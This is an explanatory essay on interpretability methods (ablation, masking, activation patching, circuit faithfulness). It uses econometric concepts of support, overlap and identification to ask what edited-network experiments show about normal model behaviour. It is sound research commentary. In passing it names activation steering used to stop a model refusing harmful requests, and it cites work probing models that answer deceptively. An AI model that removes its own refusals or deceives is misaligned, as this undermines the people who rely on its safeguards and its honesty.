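# When ablation and masking experiments stop telling us what a model does

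## What ablation, masking and patching experiments do

Ablation, masking and patching are experiments for finding out what the parts of a neural network do. In ablation, a researcher overwrites a value computed inside the network so that it no longer carries information about the input, then checks how much the network's output changes. Masking instead hides part of the input, such as a word, a patch of pixels or a column of a table. Patching replaces an internal value with the one that the same part of the network computed on a different input. Ablation and patching are the main experimental tools of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow.

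*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) compares ablation with lesion studies in neuroscience, in which losing a behaviour after damage to a brain region suggests that the region helped to produce it. But damage also puts the brain in an unusual condition, and an edited network may similarly be in a state that it never reaches on any real input. Its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it normally works. Econometrics, which estimates causes and effects from data, has a long-established vocabulary for a similar difficulty, because economists often have to say what would happen under conditions that their data do not contain.

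### The parts of a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in one Llama model. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then refines it. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes while processing a particular input.

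The model keeps a vector called the residual stream at each token position. Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers read from this vector and add their outputs back to it. An attention head working at one token gives weight to certain earlier tokens and moves information from them to its own position. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. If an attention layer receives the residual stream x and its heads output h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on, the stream leaves the layer as x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … . After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability.

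Each head adds one term to the residual stream, so a researcher can easily replace that term without changing the other heads in the same layer. Later layers take the altered stream as input, so an edit to one head normally changes what they compute.

### One ablation, step by step

In a much-studied example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The test used unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary". The main measure was the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

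To ablate a head, the researcher runs the model on the sentence and records the logit difference. The researcher then runs the model on the same sentence again, but replaces the output the head would add to the residual stream with a fixed value. All later layers compute as usual from the altered stream. The head's measured effect is the drop in logit difference between the two runs, averaged over many sentences.

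Wang and colleagues replaced the head's output with its average over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. That average still reflects the sentence's grammar but no longer carries information about which name appears twice.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the general form of the measurement as

Δ = P(model with component A ablated) − P(model),

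where P is the expected loss, a measure of error, on some chosen task. They compute the loss against the full model's own predictions, so Δ records how far the ablated model departs from the intact one, whether or not the intact one was right. Computing Δ for every head or layer and sorting the results gives an importance ranking.

Masking applies the same procedure to the input and leaves the network's internals unchanged. The researcher covers a region of an image with grey or replaces a word with a filler token, then compares the model's outputs with and without the change.

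### One patching run, and the same run in reverse

Patching needs two prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. The experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. It should answer "Paris".
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output, which should be "Rome".
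3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

The logit difference here is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that results from different prompts are comparable:

patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The effect is then 5/8, or about 0.63. A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean behaviour, and 0 means it did nothing. Researchers usually repeat the patched run for every layer or head and plot the results as a map of where the relevant information is.

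The components that activation patching finds depend on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the prompt locates those that store the language. Patching will not find components that treat both prompts alike, even if the answer depends on them. For example, patching between prompts about two political leaders will find the components that distinguish the leaders but miss those that determine that the answer should be a country.

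Patching can run in two directions. Denoising, as Heimersheim and Nanda call it, restores a clean value in a corrupted run to test whether that value is enough to bring the behaviour back. If it is, researchers describe the value as sufficient. Noising writes a corrupted value into a clean run to test whether the behaviour survives without the clean value. If it doesn't, they describe the clean value as necessary. The two directions can identify different components.

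Calling a component "necessary" or "sufficient" is a weaker claim than it seems. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that both terms apply only to the prompts in the experiment. Sufficiency is also easy to show late in the network, because a late component's clean value already reflects the clean values of everything that fed into it. For example, restoring the whole residual stream at the final position just before the last step would always recover the answer, but would not show how the model found it.

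### From single effects to circuits

Researchers often go beyond listing important parts and look for a circuit, a subset of components that they claim carries out a given behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary-and-John task has 26 attention heads. In its core, some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. Programs can also search for circuits. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes one such program, ACDC, as removing connections whose patching changes the outcome by less than a set threshold.

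The usual test of a proposed circuit is faithfulness, meaning how much of the behaviour survives when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the common version as a percentage:

faithfulness = (logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated) / (logit difference of the full model) × 100.

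The 26 heads scored 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so their faithfulness was 87%. Here, "everything outside the circuit" means only the other attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running, and when they separately knocked out all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task. They also report that a simpler circuit, without two of the full circuit's seven groups of heads, was about equally faithful, so a high score does not establish which circuit is right.

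Faithfulness tests come in several forms. Miller and colleagues set out four, which differ in the starting prompt and in which components the researcher overwrites:

| Prompt the model runs on | What the researcher does | Result that supports the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablates the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Restores clean values in the circuit | The behaviour returns |
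| Clean | Ablates everything outside the circuit | The behaviour stays |
| Corrupted | Restores clean values everywhere outside the circuit | The behaviour stays absent |

Experimenters must also choose details such as the replacement value and whether to overwrite whole components or only the connections between them. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They also found that seemingly small changes in procedure greatly affected faithfulness scores, and concluded that the scores partly reflect the experimenter's choices.

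It therefore seems sensible to ask for more than one kind of result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats evidence for a circuit as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used in the search.

### Why researchers prefer these experiments to probes

The main alternative is to observe the network without changing it. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech or the truth of a statement, from a model's activations. If the probe is accurate, the information is present in the activations, but it may not affect what the model does. For instance, it may be a by-product of something else the model computes.

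The accuracy can also come from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) checked for this with control tasks, in which they gave each word a random label and trained probes to predict the labels. A probe that does well on these tasks can memorise arbitrary pairings, so its success on a real property is weaker evidence about the model.

Several groups have tested whether models use the information that probes can read from their activations. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises work by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who erased a property from a model's activations and measured how much its performance fell. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read the property and how much performance depended on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for models that verify factual statements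 truthfully or deceptively. Interventions suggested that many of the features a probe relied on were readouts that did not drive the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by patching or a similar intervention.

Intervening on a model avoids confounding, a common problem in economics. People with university degrees earn more than people without them, but they also differ in family background, ability and much else, and some of those differences affect both the degree and the wage. When a researcher ablates an attention head, no outside factor influences both the head's value and the model's output, because the researcher sets the value directly. The researcher can also run the same input with and without the edit while holding everything else fixed, whereas no economist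 can observe the same person both with and without a degree. Geiger and colleagues emphasize that a network's variables, unlike those of brains or economies, can be measured and manipulated exactly.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes activation patching as a way to make "definitive causal claims". This is right for the edited network, because the edit caused the change in output, but researchers usually want to draw conclusions about the unedited network.

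### The missing "off" setting

A component cannot be switched off, because the layers after it expect a vector of a certain size. The experimenter must replace its output with some value, and the later layers will respond to any value, including zero. Wang and colleagues call zero arbitrary because later components may depend on a head's average output as a kind of constant. Li and Janson distinguish two effects of ablation. It deletes information about the input, and it may also insert false information, which can conflict with what the remaining components carry. In that case, the later layers receive a combination of values that may never occur on any real input, and training gave them no reason to handle it sensibly. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) observes that interventions assume the edited states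 are realistic for the model, and that researchers often leave this assumption untested. A large drop in logit difference could mean that the model needed the head's information, or that the replacement disrupted the later layers.

In econometrics, an estimand is the exact quantity that a study is trying to learn, stated before any method for learning it. Li and Janson give one of the few explicit examples in this literature. They define a component's importance by the best performance the model could have achieved on a task without it, and then choose a replacement value to match that definition. How much the component contributes when the model runs normally is a different estimand, and its value may differ.

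An answer is identified if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it. With enough prompts, a researcher can measure as precisely as they like how GPT-2 small's logit difference changes when a particular average replaces a particular head's output. More prompts of the same kind will not determine what the head contributes in normal operation. That requires a further assumption connecting the edited states to the natural ones, such as that the edit did not activate a usually dormant computation.

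Interpretability papers seldom state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a causal claim follows from the evidence. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten papers and found none with a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. The sample was small and hand-picked, and a follow-up on 30 papers relied on titles and abstracts, so neither count measures how common the omission is across the field. *Position* also argues, independently of the counts, that papers tend to offer a good faithfulness score or a large ablation effect as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify it.

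## Support: which internal states a model ever produces

A natural state is a joint setting of activations that the network produces on some real input. To interpret an ablation, a researcher needs to know whether the edited state is natural, or at least close to a natural one. Econometrics makes this idea precise with the support of a distribution, and has a well-developed account of what researchers can infer from data about points outside it.

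### Extrapolation off the support

Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, describes extrapolation as predicting an outcome y at a value of x where there are no data on y. The quantity to predict is E(y | x), the average of y among cases with that x, for example the average wage of people with x years of schooling. A value x₀ is on the support of x if there is a positive probability of observing x within any distance of x₀, however small, and off it otherwise.

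When x₀ is on the support, a researcher can learn E(y | x₀) with very little prior knowledge. If x₀ occurs with positive probability, they average y over the cases where x equals x₀. If x is continuous, exact matches never occur, so they average y over the cases within a distance δ of x₀ and reduce δ as the sample grows. This local average converges to E(y | x₀) if E(y | x) is continuous at x₀, y has finite variance, and δ shrinks slowly enough that the number of cases within δ of x₀ keeps growing.

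Now suppose that no case ever falls within a distance d₀ of x₀. Once δ is smaller than d₀, the window contains no cases to average. A better method would not help, because samples can at best reveal the joint distribution of x and y, which would be the same whatever y would be at x₀.

Even if a relationship is smooth, the answer at x₀ may be far from the answer at x₁, the nearest point on the support. Manski explains that continuity guarantees that E(y | x) is near E(y | x₁) when x is near x₁, but does not determine how near x must be. Continuity alone therefore can't establish whether x₀ is near enough.

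An assumption about the whole function makes it possible to predict off the support. If E(y | x) is a straight line, data on the support determine the line, which gives a prediction everywhere. But the assumption could be wrong, and we can detect the error only where there are data. One researcher might fit a line and another a curve that matches it everywhere on the support but differs off it. No further sample of the same kind would show which is right, and Manski calls this type of failure "inherently not detectable". The researchers can only debate which model is more plausible, or collect data at new values of x where the predictions differ.

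Unlike most economists, an interpretability researcher can collect data at a state x₀ outside the support by writing x₀ into the network and recording the output. Ablations do this, so the network's behaviour off the support is easy to observe, but that behaviour does not by itself show what the network does on ordinary inputs.

### Components that cannot vary alone

Manski also considers an x with two parts, w and v. A researcher wants to know how the outcome changes when w changes and v stays fixed:

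E(y | w = w₁, v) − E(y | w = w₀, v).

Suppose w = f(v) throughout the population. Economists call this functional dependence. For any v, only the value f(v) ever occurs, so at most one of the two points in the comparison is on the support. For example, in a survey done on a single day, date of birth determines age. The survey may include many people of each age and many born in each recent year, but no 40-year-old shares a date of birth with a 50-year-old, so nobody can compare the two ages while holding date of birth fixed.

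A network's input determines all its activations, and an attention head's output is a fixed function of the residual stream entering its layer. If a researcher overwrites the head's output but leaves the incoming stream unchanged, no input produces that combination of stream and output, unless the new output equals the old one. This is true even when the head often produces the new output on other prompts.

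Late activations also constrain early ones. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that if training starts from randomly drawn parameters, different prompts give a standard transformer language model different final states at the last token with probability one. The paper also reports billions of comparisons across six language models, which found no two prompts with the same state. The last token's final state therefore determines the prompt, and the prompt determines every other activation. The proof assumes smooth mathematical operations, so it does not cover quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory.

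Economists usually discuss missing combinations under the name overlap, or positivity. Let T be 1 for people who receive a treatment and 0 for those who do not, and let X be their background characteristics, or covariates. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states the condition as

0 < e(X) < 1, where e(X) = P(T = 1 | X).

Overlap requires every kind of person to have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. For a network, let T indicate whether a head outputs one particular value, let X be the incoming residual stream, and let e(X) be the probability that T = 1 given X. In natural runs X determines the head's output, so e(X) is always 0 or 1 and overlap fails for every X.

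An ablation experiment has overlap in one sense, because the researcher can run any prompt with or without the edit. But it gets that overlap by creating combinations that never occur in natural runs.

### Two networks that agree on every input

For example, two tiny networks could each receive a number x that is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each network has two components, a and b, which both equal x. The function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

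- Network 1 outputs a + ReLU(a − b).
- Network 2 outputs a.

Since a and b are always equal, the ReLU term is always zero and both networks output x. Nobody could tell them apart from natural runs, even with a complete record of a, b and the output. Now suppose that x = 3 and a researcher removes b:

| What replaces b | Resulting state (a, b) | Output of network 1 | Output of network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
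| Nothing (no edit) | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Zero | (3, 0) | 6 | 3 |
| The mean of b, which is 2 | (3, 2) | 4 | 3 |
| The value of b on a randomly chosen input | (3, 0), (3, 1), (3, 2), (3, 3) or (3, 4) | 4.2 on average | 3 |

The 4.2 is the average of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 3. Removing b therefore has an effect of 3, 1 or 1.2 in network 1, depending on the replacement value, and no effect in network 2.

Each replacement value is one that b normally takes, since b equals 0 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 2. But the joint support contains only the five points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and most of the edited states are not among them. An ablation study would rank b as important in one network and irrelevant in the other, although both networks produce the same output on every input they will ever receive. The study would have detected a real difference in how the networks are built, but whether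 that difference counts as b "contributing" to network 1's normal output depends on what the researcher means by a contribution.

Knowing that a network is linear would not always help. Suppose we know that the output has the form pa + qb, and that b = a in every natural run. We can learn only that p + q = 1 from those runs, so the output could come entirely from a, entirely from b, or half from each. Manski notes that a linear model can separate two variables only if the function linking them is nonlinear, and here that function is linear.

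An ablation can push a model outside its support without distorting the result. If the researcher replaces b with 4, network 1 is in the state (3, 4), which is no more natural than (3, 2), but the network still outputs 3. An unnatural state is a reason to doubt an ablation result, but only further evidence can show whether the doubt is justified.

### Patching the whole state

A researcher can be certain of staying on the support by overwriting the whole state with values from a single input. If both a and b are given the values they have at x = 1, the state is (1, 1) and both networks output 1, just as they would if run on x = 1. Similarly, if a researcher replaces a language model's entire residual stream at one layer, across every token position, with the values from another prompt, the later layers behave exactly as they would on that prompt. Neither experiment isolates any part of the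 network.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports patching the last layer's output at the answer position, which guarantees recovery, as a check on its procedure. Patching one layer earlier was more informative because the remaining layer still processed corrupted values at every other position, and recovery was nearly complete. But this patch put the model in a state that mixed activations from two different inputs.

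Most patching experiments involve such mixtures. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, and then moving to single heads, MLP outputs or neurons. They add that patching tends to move a model less far from its usual states than ablation does. This seems plausible when the two prompts are closely matched, because most activations will then be similar in both. But the patched state can still fall outside the support. Grant and colleagues prove that patching individual coordinates between natural states will eventually produce an unnatural one, unless the natural states fill a box aligned with the coordinate axes, where each coordinate can vary independently of the others.

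### How strict the definition should be

Taken literally, the definition of support excludes almost every edited state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, studied activation steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, for example to stop it refusing harmful requests. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so it can receive only a finite number of prompts. The states those prompts produce, called natural states here, are separate points in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered state is almost surely not one of them. Someone could choose a steering vector that produces a natural state at one token, but the match would almost surely fail at the next. The proof covers only steering, but natural states are so sparse that most ablated and partly patched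 states probably miss them too.

Mishra and colleagues tested three small chat models with two kinds of steering and ten prompts for each kind. They used an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. The algorithm recovered every prompt from the natural activations, but on the steered activations it failed at the first token every time. When Mishra and colleagues made it choose whichever token gave the closest activations, it reconstructed the original prompt in most cases. The steered states were outside the support, but the natural states closest to them were usually still those of the original prompt.

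An exact match is too strict a standard for most purposes, because even a small rounding error would violate it. A researcher needs to know whether an edited state is close enough to natural ones for the network to behave as it normally does. Mishra and colleagues do not settle how close steered states come to natural ones. Manski's objection to continuity also applies here, since the distance between two activations alone does not show whether the network will respond to both states in the same way.

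### How distance limits disagreement

Distance from the data is more useful when combined with an assumption about how fast the outcome can change. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2006) address political scientists who use regression models to answer "what if" questions. Such a model will produce an answer for any input. If it estimates that one more year of education adds $1,000 to annual income, it also implies that 50 more years would add $50,000. Confidence intervals widen farther from the data, but they are calculated assuming that the model is right.

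King and Zeng define model dependence as the gap between the predictions of two models that fit the data about equally well. Call the models g₁ and g₂, let x be the point in question, and let X* be a central point in the data or in a large cluster of data near x. They make two assumptions:

1. The models agree where data are plentiful, so g₁(X*) ≈ g₂(X*).
2. Neither model has unlimited slope. For some finite numbers L₁ and L₂, |g₁(x) − g₁(X*)| ≤ L₁‖x − X*‖ and |g₂(x) − g₂(X*)| ≤ L₂‖x − X*‖.

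The symbol ‖x − X*‖ means the distance between x and X*. Adding and subtracting the values at X* gives

g₁(x) − g₂(x) = [g₁(x) − g₁(X*)] − [g₂(x) − g₂(X*)] + [g₁(X*) − g₂(X*)].

The last bracket is close to zero by the first assumption. The other two can be no larger than L₁‖x − X*‖ and L₂‖x − X*‖ by the second. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so, approximately,

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂)‖x − X*‖.

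In the worst case, the two models agree at X* and move apart as steeply as their slopes allow, so the bound on their disagreement grows in proportion to the distance from X*.

The two tiny networks satisfy this bound. Network 1 has a steepest slope of √5, or about 2.24, network 2 has a steepest slope of 1, and both give the same output at (3, 3). Replacing b with its mean moves the state a distance of 1, so the outputs can differ by at most 3.24, and they differ by 1. Replacing b with zero moves the state a distance of 3, so the outputs can differ by at most 9.7, and they differ by 3.

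For a real network, g₁ could be what the network computes and g₂ a researcher's simplified account of it. The account might match the network on every natural state and still fail badly on ablated ones. The bound does not imply that it will fail, since two models may also agree far from the data. The bound usually can't be calculated either, because L₁ and L₂ depend on slopes in regions without data. In King and Zeng's setting, its main use is to show that questions further from the data carry more risk. Someone who knew the slopes could use them to put limits on the answer itself.

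### The convex-hull test

King and Zeng also propose a yes-or-no test of whether a question is too far from the data, based on whether it falls outside the data's convex hull. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them. With one variable, it is the range from the minimum to the maximum, and with two, it is the shape of an elastic band stretched around the points. King and Zeng call a prediction inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation.

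Computing the hull is impractical with many variables, since with n observations and k variables it can have on the order of n^(k/2) faces. King and Zeng avoid this by checking directly whether x is inside. A point is inside if it is a weighted average of the data points, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, can determine in seconds whether such weights exist.

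King and Zeng's main application, like an ablation, changes one variable and holds the others fixed. They asked what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996 while its other measured characteristics stayed the same. This case lies outside the hull because the data contain no autocracy similar enough to Canada. The same change to Poland in 1990 lies inside the hull. They then switched every full democracy in the data to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy, one at a time. Of the 5,814 resulting cases, each for one country in one year, only 28.4% were inside the hull.

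King and Zeng also recommend measuring distance. Their measure takes the gap between two cases on each variable, divides it by that variable's range, and averages the results. About a quarter of the data lay within 0.1 of a hypothetical democratic Hungary in 1989, but almost none lay that close to a democratic Saudi Arabia in 1996. The distance and hull tests can disagree, because a point just outside the hull may be closer to most of the data than a point in an empty region inside it. In *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* (2007), King and Zeng consider such exceptions a trivially small part of the space.

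Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A comment on diagnostic tools for counterfactual inference*, argued that both tests are too severe. In their simulations, the tests often detected extrapolation when there was no risk of extrapolation bias. They called this the n/k problem, because false alarms became more likely as the number of data points, n, fell relative to the number of explanatory variables, k.

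King and Zeng (2009) reply in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* that the critics had changed the definition of extrapolation. King and Zeng define it by the observed data, while the critics used the support of an assumed population, meaning every value that could occur in principle. Suppose the observations are 0, 1 and 3. If they come from a Poisson distribution, which covers all non-negative whole numbers, then 200 is in the population's support, but a prediction at 200 would still rest almost entirely on the model. If the population is normally distributed, its support includes every real number, so no prediction would ever count as extrapolation by the critics' definition.

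King and Zeng also deny that the n/k problem is a fault in the test. When they reran the simulations, the average distance from a data point to its nearest match in the other treatment group grew as variables were added and as the sample shrank. Ten variables, each divided into ten ranges, give 10 billion combinations, so 1,000 observations leave nearly all of them empty. They accept that the critics' definition can be reasonable for someone who is certain about the population, the form of the model and its stability.

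The reply is persuasive for social data, where researchers almost never have that certainty. With networks, however, researchers can generate an almost unlimited number of natural states, so n is not fixed. Activations also depend on one another so tightly that most points inside the hull may be off the support, a case King and Zeng treat as a rare exception.

Mean ablation of a layer's entire state always passes the test, because an average of natural states is inside their hull by definition. But the mean may be a state that no input produces. Suppose that one component equals x and another equals x², with x again between 0 and 4, and that their joint mean is (2, 6). No input produces this state, because the second component is always 4 when the first is 2.

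### Hulls and overlap in high dimensions

The hull test can also be far too strict. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) examines how often a new data point falls inside the hull of existing ones. It cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point is inside the hull goes to one if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d existing points, and to zero if there are fewer. This threshold is about 10 trillion points for 100 dimensions and about 10⁷⁴ for 512.

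The pattern also appeared in the internal activations of a trained image network. Balestriero and colleagues took the network's 512-dimensional representation of ImageNet photos and kept a random selection of dimensions. Of 100,000 test images, 90% fell inside the hull of a million training images when they kept 10 dimensions, 26% when they kept 20 and 1% when they kept 30. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), which concerns deaths from severe sepsis, likewise notes that hull-based overlap is hard to obtain with even a moderate number of covariates.

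This makes the test a poor way to tell whether an edit has produced an unnatural state. With hundreds of dimensions, almost every unedited state from a new input would also fail it.

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) objects that high-dimensional data may have a simpler structure, since images often lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the number of pixels. Balestriero and colleagues had already tested an extreme case, in which all the data lay on a one-dimensional curve. The number of data points needed to enclose new ones still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contained the curve. A simpler structure therefore does little to bring new points inside the hull, but it may well give them close neighbours. For activations, the distance to the nearest natural states looks more informative than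 the hull test.

Balestriero and colleagues also point out that networks perform well on test data outside the hull, and conclude that extrapolation in this sense is not necessarily something to avoid. Their evidence comes from new inputs of the same kind as the training data, so it does not show that networks also perform well in states that researchers create by editing.

Overlap is harder to satisfy in high dimensions for a different reason, which D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) describe in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Economists control for many covariates so that hidden differences between treated and untreated people don't distort the comparison. But the more covariates they include, the better those covariates predict who was treated, and the closer e(X) comes to 0 or 1. Many statistical methods need strict overlap, which keeps e(X) between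 η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero.

D'Amour and colleagues show how much this condition rules out. If the two groups are equally large and the p covariates are independent with a standard deviation of 1, their result implies that

average difference in covariate means ≤ √(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p.

With η = 0.1, the numerator is about 2.67. The groups' means can then differ by at most 0.27 standard deviations on average with 100 covariates, and by at most 0.027 with 10,000. Many small differences can together reveal which group a case belongs to, so under strict overlap the average difference must shrink as covariates are added. The limit is looser when the covariates are strongly correlated, as activations often may be, so these figures should not be applied directly to a network. Dropping the cases that lack overlap is a common remedy, but in high dimensions it can discard most of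 the sample.

Another of their results carries over more easily. Under strict overlap, no classifier can tell treated from untreated cases with an accuracy above 1 − η. Suppose a researcher collects equal numbers of natural and edited states and trains a classifier to distinguish them. If it is right 99% of the time on new examples, strict overlap fails for any η above 0.01. A low score is harder to interpret, because a better classifier might still separate the two groups. A high score shows only that the states differ, and the later layers might ignore whatever difference the classifier detected.

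## Identification: what question an ablation result answers

The parallel with econometrics breaks where an edit takes a network off the support, because a researcher can simply compute the outcome. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as a chain of equations with no random terms:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂).

X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two layers, and Y is the output. Ablating H₂ replaces its equation with a constant but leaves f₁ and f₃, the functions for H₁ and Y, unchanged. The input and the edit then determine the output exactly, no matter how unnatural the edited state is.

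The claim that the researcher draws from that output may still be unidentified.

### Three estimands

Researchers often use the same ablation result to answer three different questions, each with its own estimand:

| Estimand | Example | Is an off-support ablation direct evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Edited behaviour | How far does the logit difference fall when an average replaces this head's output? | Yes |
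| Natural contribution | How much does this head add to the logit difference on ordinary sentences? | No, unless the edited and natural runs rely on the same computations |
| Algorithm | Does the model find the right name by ruling out the repeated one? | Only if the proposed algorithm predicts what the edit will do |

Edited behaviour is easy to estimate. Asiaee defines it as an average score,

θ = E[S(X, I)],

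where X comes from a stated distribution of inputs and I from a stated distribution of edits. A standard bound implies that 738 random tests, a number fixed in advance, will estimate a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But the answer applies only to the stated edits. In one of Asiaee's examples, each edit swaps every variable, with probability p, for its value on another input. A result for p = 0.1 concerns mild edits and need not hold for p = 0.5, where the edits are far more severe.

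Researchers need to define natural contribution before they can measure it. Suppose a network outputs a + 2b, where b is 3 on some input and averages 2. The contribution of b on that input could be 6, the whole term, or 2, the term's difference from its average. Both answers are reasonable, and more data would not help a researcher choose between them.

An algorithm claim is a claim that a simpler procedure matches the network. Asiaee requires the match to hold on ordinary inputs and also when a researcher makes corresponding changes to the procedure and the network. For example, if a model works by ruling out the repeated name, then changing its record of which name was repeated should change its answer. If the answer stays the same, that counts against the algorithm. But the algorithm doesn't specify what happens when a vector of zeros replaces that record, so a strange result there is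 little evidence for or against it.

### From "the output changed" to "the model uses it"

*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends ablation as the test of whether a component is necessary for a behaviour. To conclude that the model normally uses the component, a researcher needs all of these premises:

1. The edit removed that component and nothing else.
2. The score can register the loss.
3. The loss is greater than similar damage elsewhere would cause, and is specific to the behaviour.
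4. The score fell because information was missing, and not because the replacement value disrupted later layers.
5. The computations that turned the edit into a lower score also operate on natural inputs.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) checked several of these in GPT-2 small. In the main task, which was copying, the model saw four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth.

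Ablation code can remove the wrong thing. GPT-2 places the outputs of a layer's twelve heads side by side, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Huang found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, which removes a bit of every head. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from a correct ablation, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

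The choice of score also mattered, because GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic problems that Huang used for comparison. Accuracy on the arithmetic problems couldn't fall any further, and accuracy on the copying examples may stay near 100% even when the model becomes much less confident. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which can change even when accuracy doesn't.

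Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average for randomly chosen heads was 0.029, and none of 1,000 random sets of five matched the chosen ones. But ablating the chosen heads also lowered the log-probability of correct arithmetic answers, by about 0.27. About 8% of random sets produced a gap between the two tasks at least as large as the chosen heads did, and in a bigger rerun 27% did. The heads clearly matter to the model's output, but the experiment doesn't establish that they matter to copying in particular.

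Huang replaced the heads' outputs only with zero, and acknowledges that part of the effect could come from putting the model in an unfamiliar state. Even if none of it did, the premise about natural inputs would need separate evidence. Zeroing b in network 1, one of the two tiny networks that agree on every input, changes the output only by switching on a term that is otherwise always zero.

### Real structure that may never operate

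Defenders of ablation can reply that the edit changes no weights. Every later layer applies the same function as in an ordinary run, so if zeroing b changes network 1's output, the network must contain something that depends on b. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Ablating b reveals the difference between the two tiny networks in the same way.

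This is a good defence of ablation as a way to learn about a network's structure, but that structure may never operate. For example, deleting network 1's extra term would not change any output the network ever produces. Researchers who study masking similarly disagree about whether an explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data".

The economist Trygve Haavelmo drew much the same distinction in 1944. A factor's potential influence is how much it could change an outcome, which depends only on the equation relating the two. Its factual influence is how much of the variation in a particular set of data comes from it. A factor can have a large potential influence and almost no factual influence, for instance if it hardly varies in that data.

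Haavelmo proposed measuring factual influence with what we would now call an ablation. His method replaces the factor with the constant that changes the predicted outcomes least across the data, then measures the change that remains. Li and Janson arrived at a similar definition of a component's importance 80 years later. In network 1, replacing b with 4 leaves the output unchanged on every input, so b has no factual influence, though it has potential influence. Haavelmo's measure is only one possible definition of a natural contribution, and it still involves unnatural states, such as a = 0 with b = 4.

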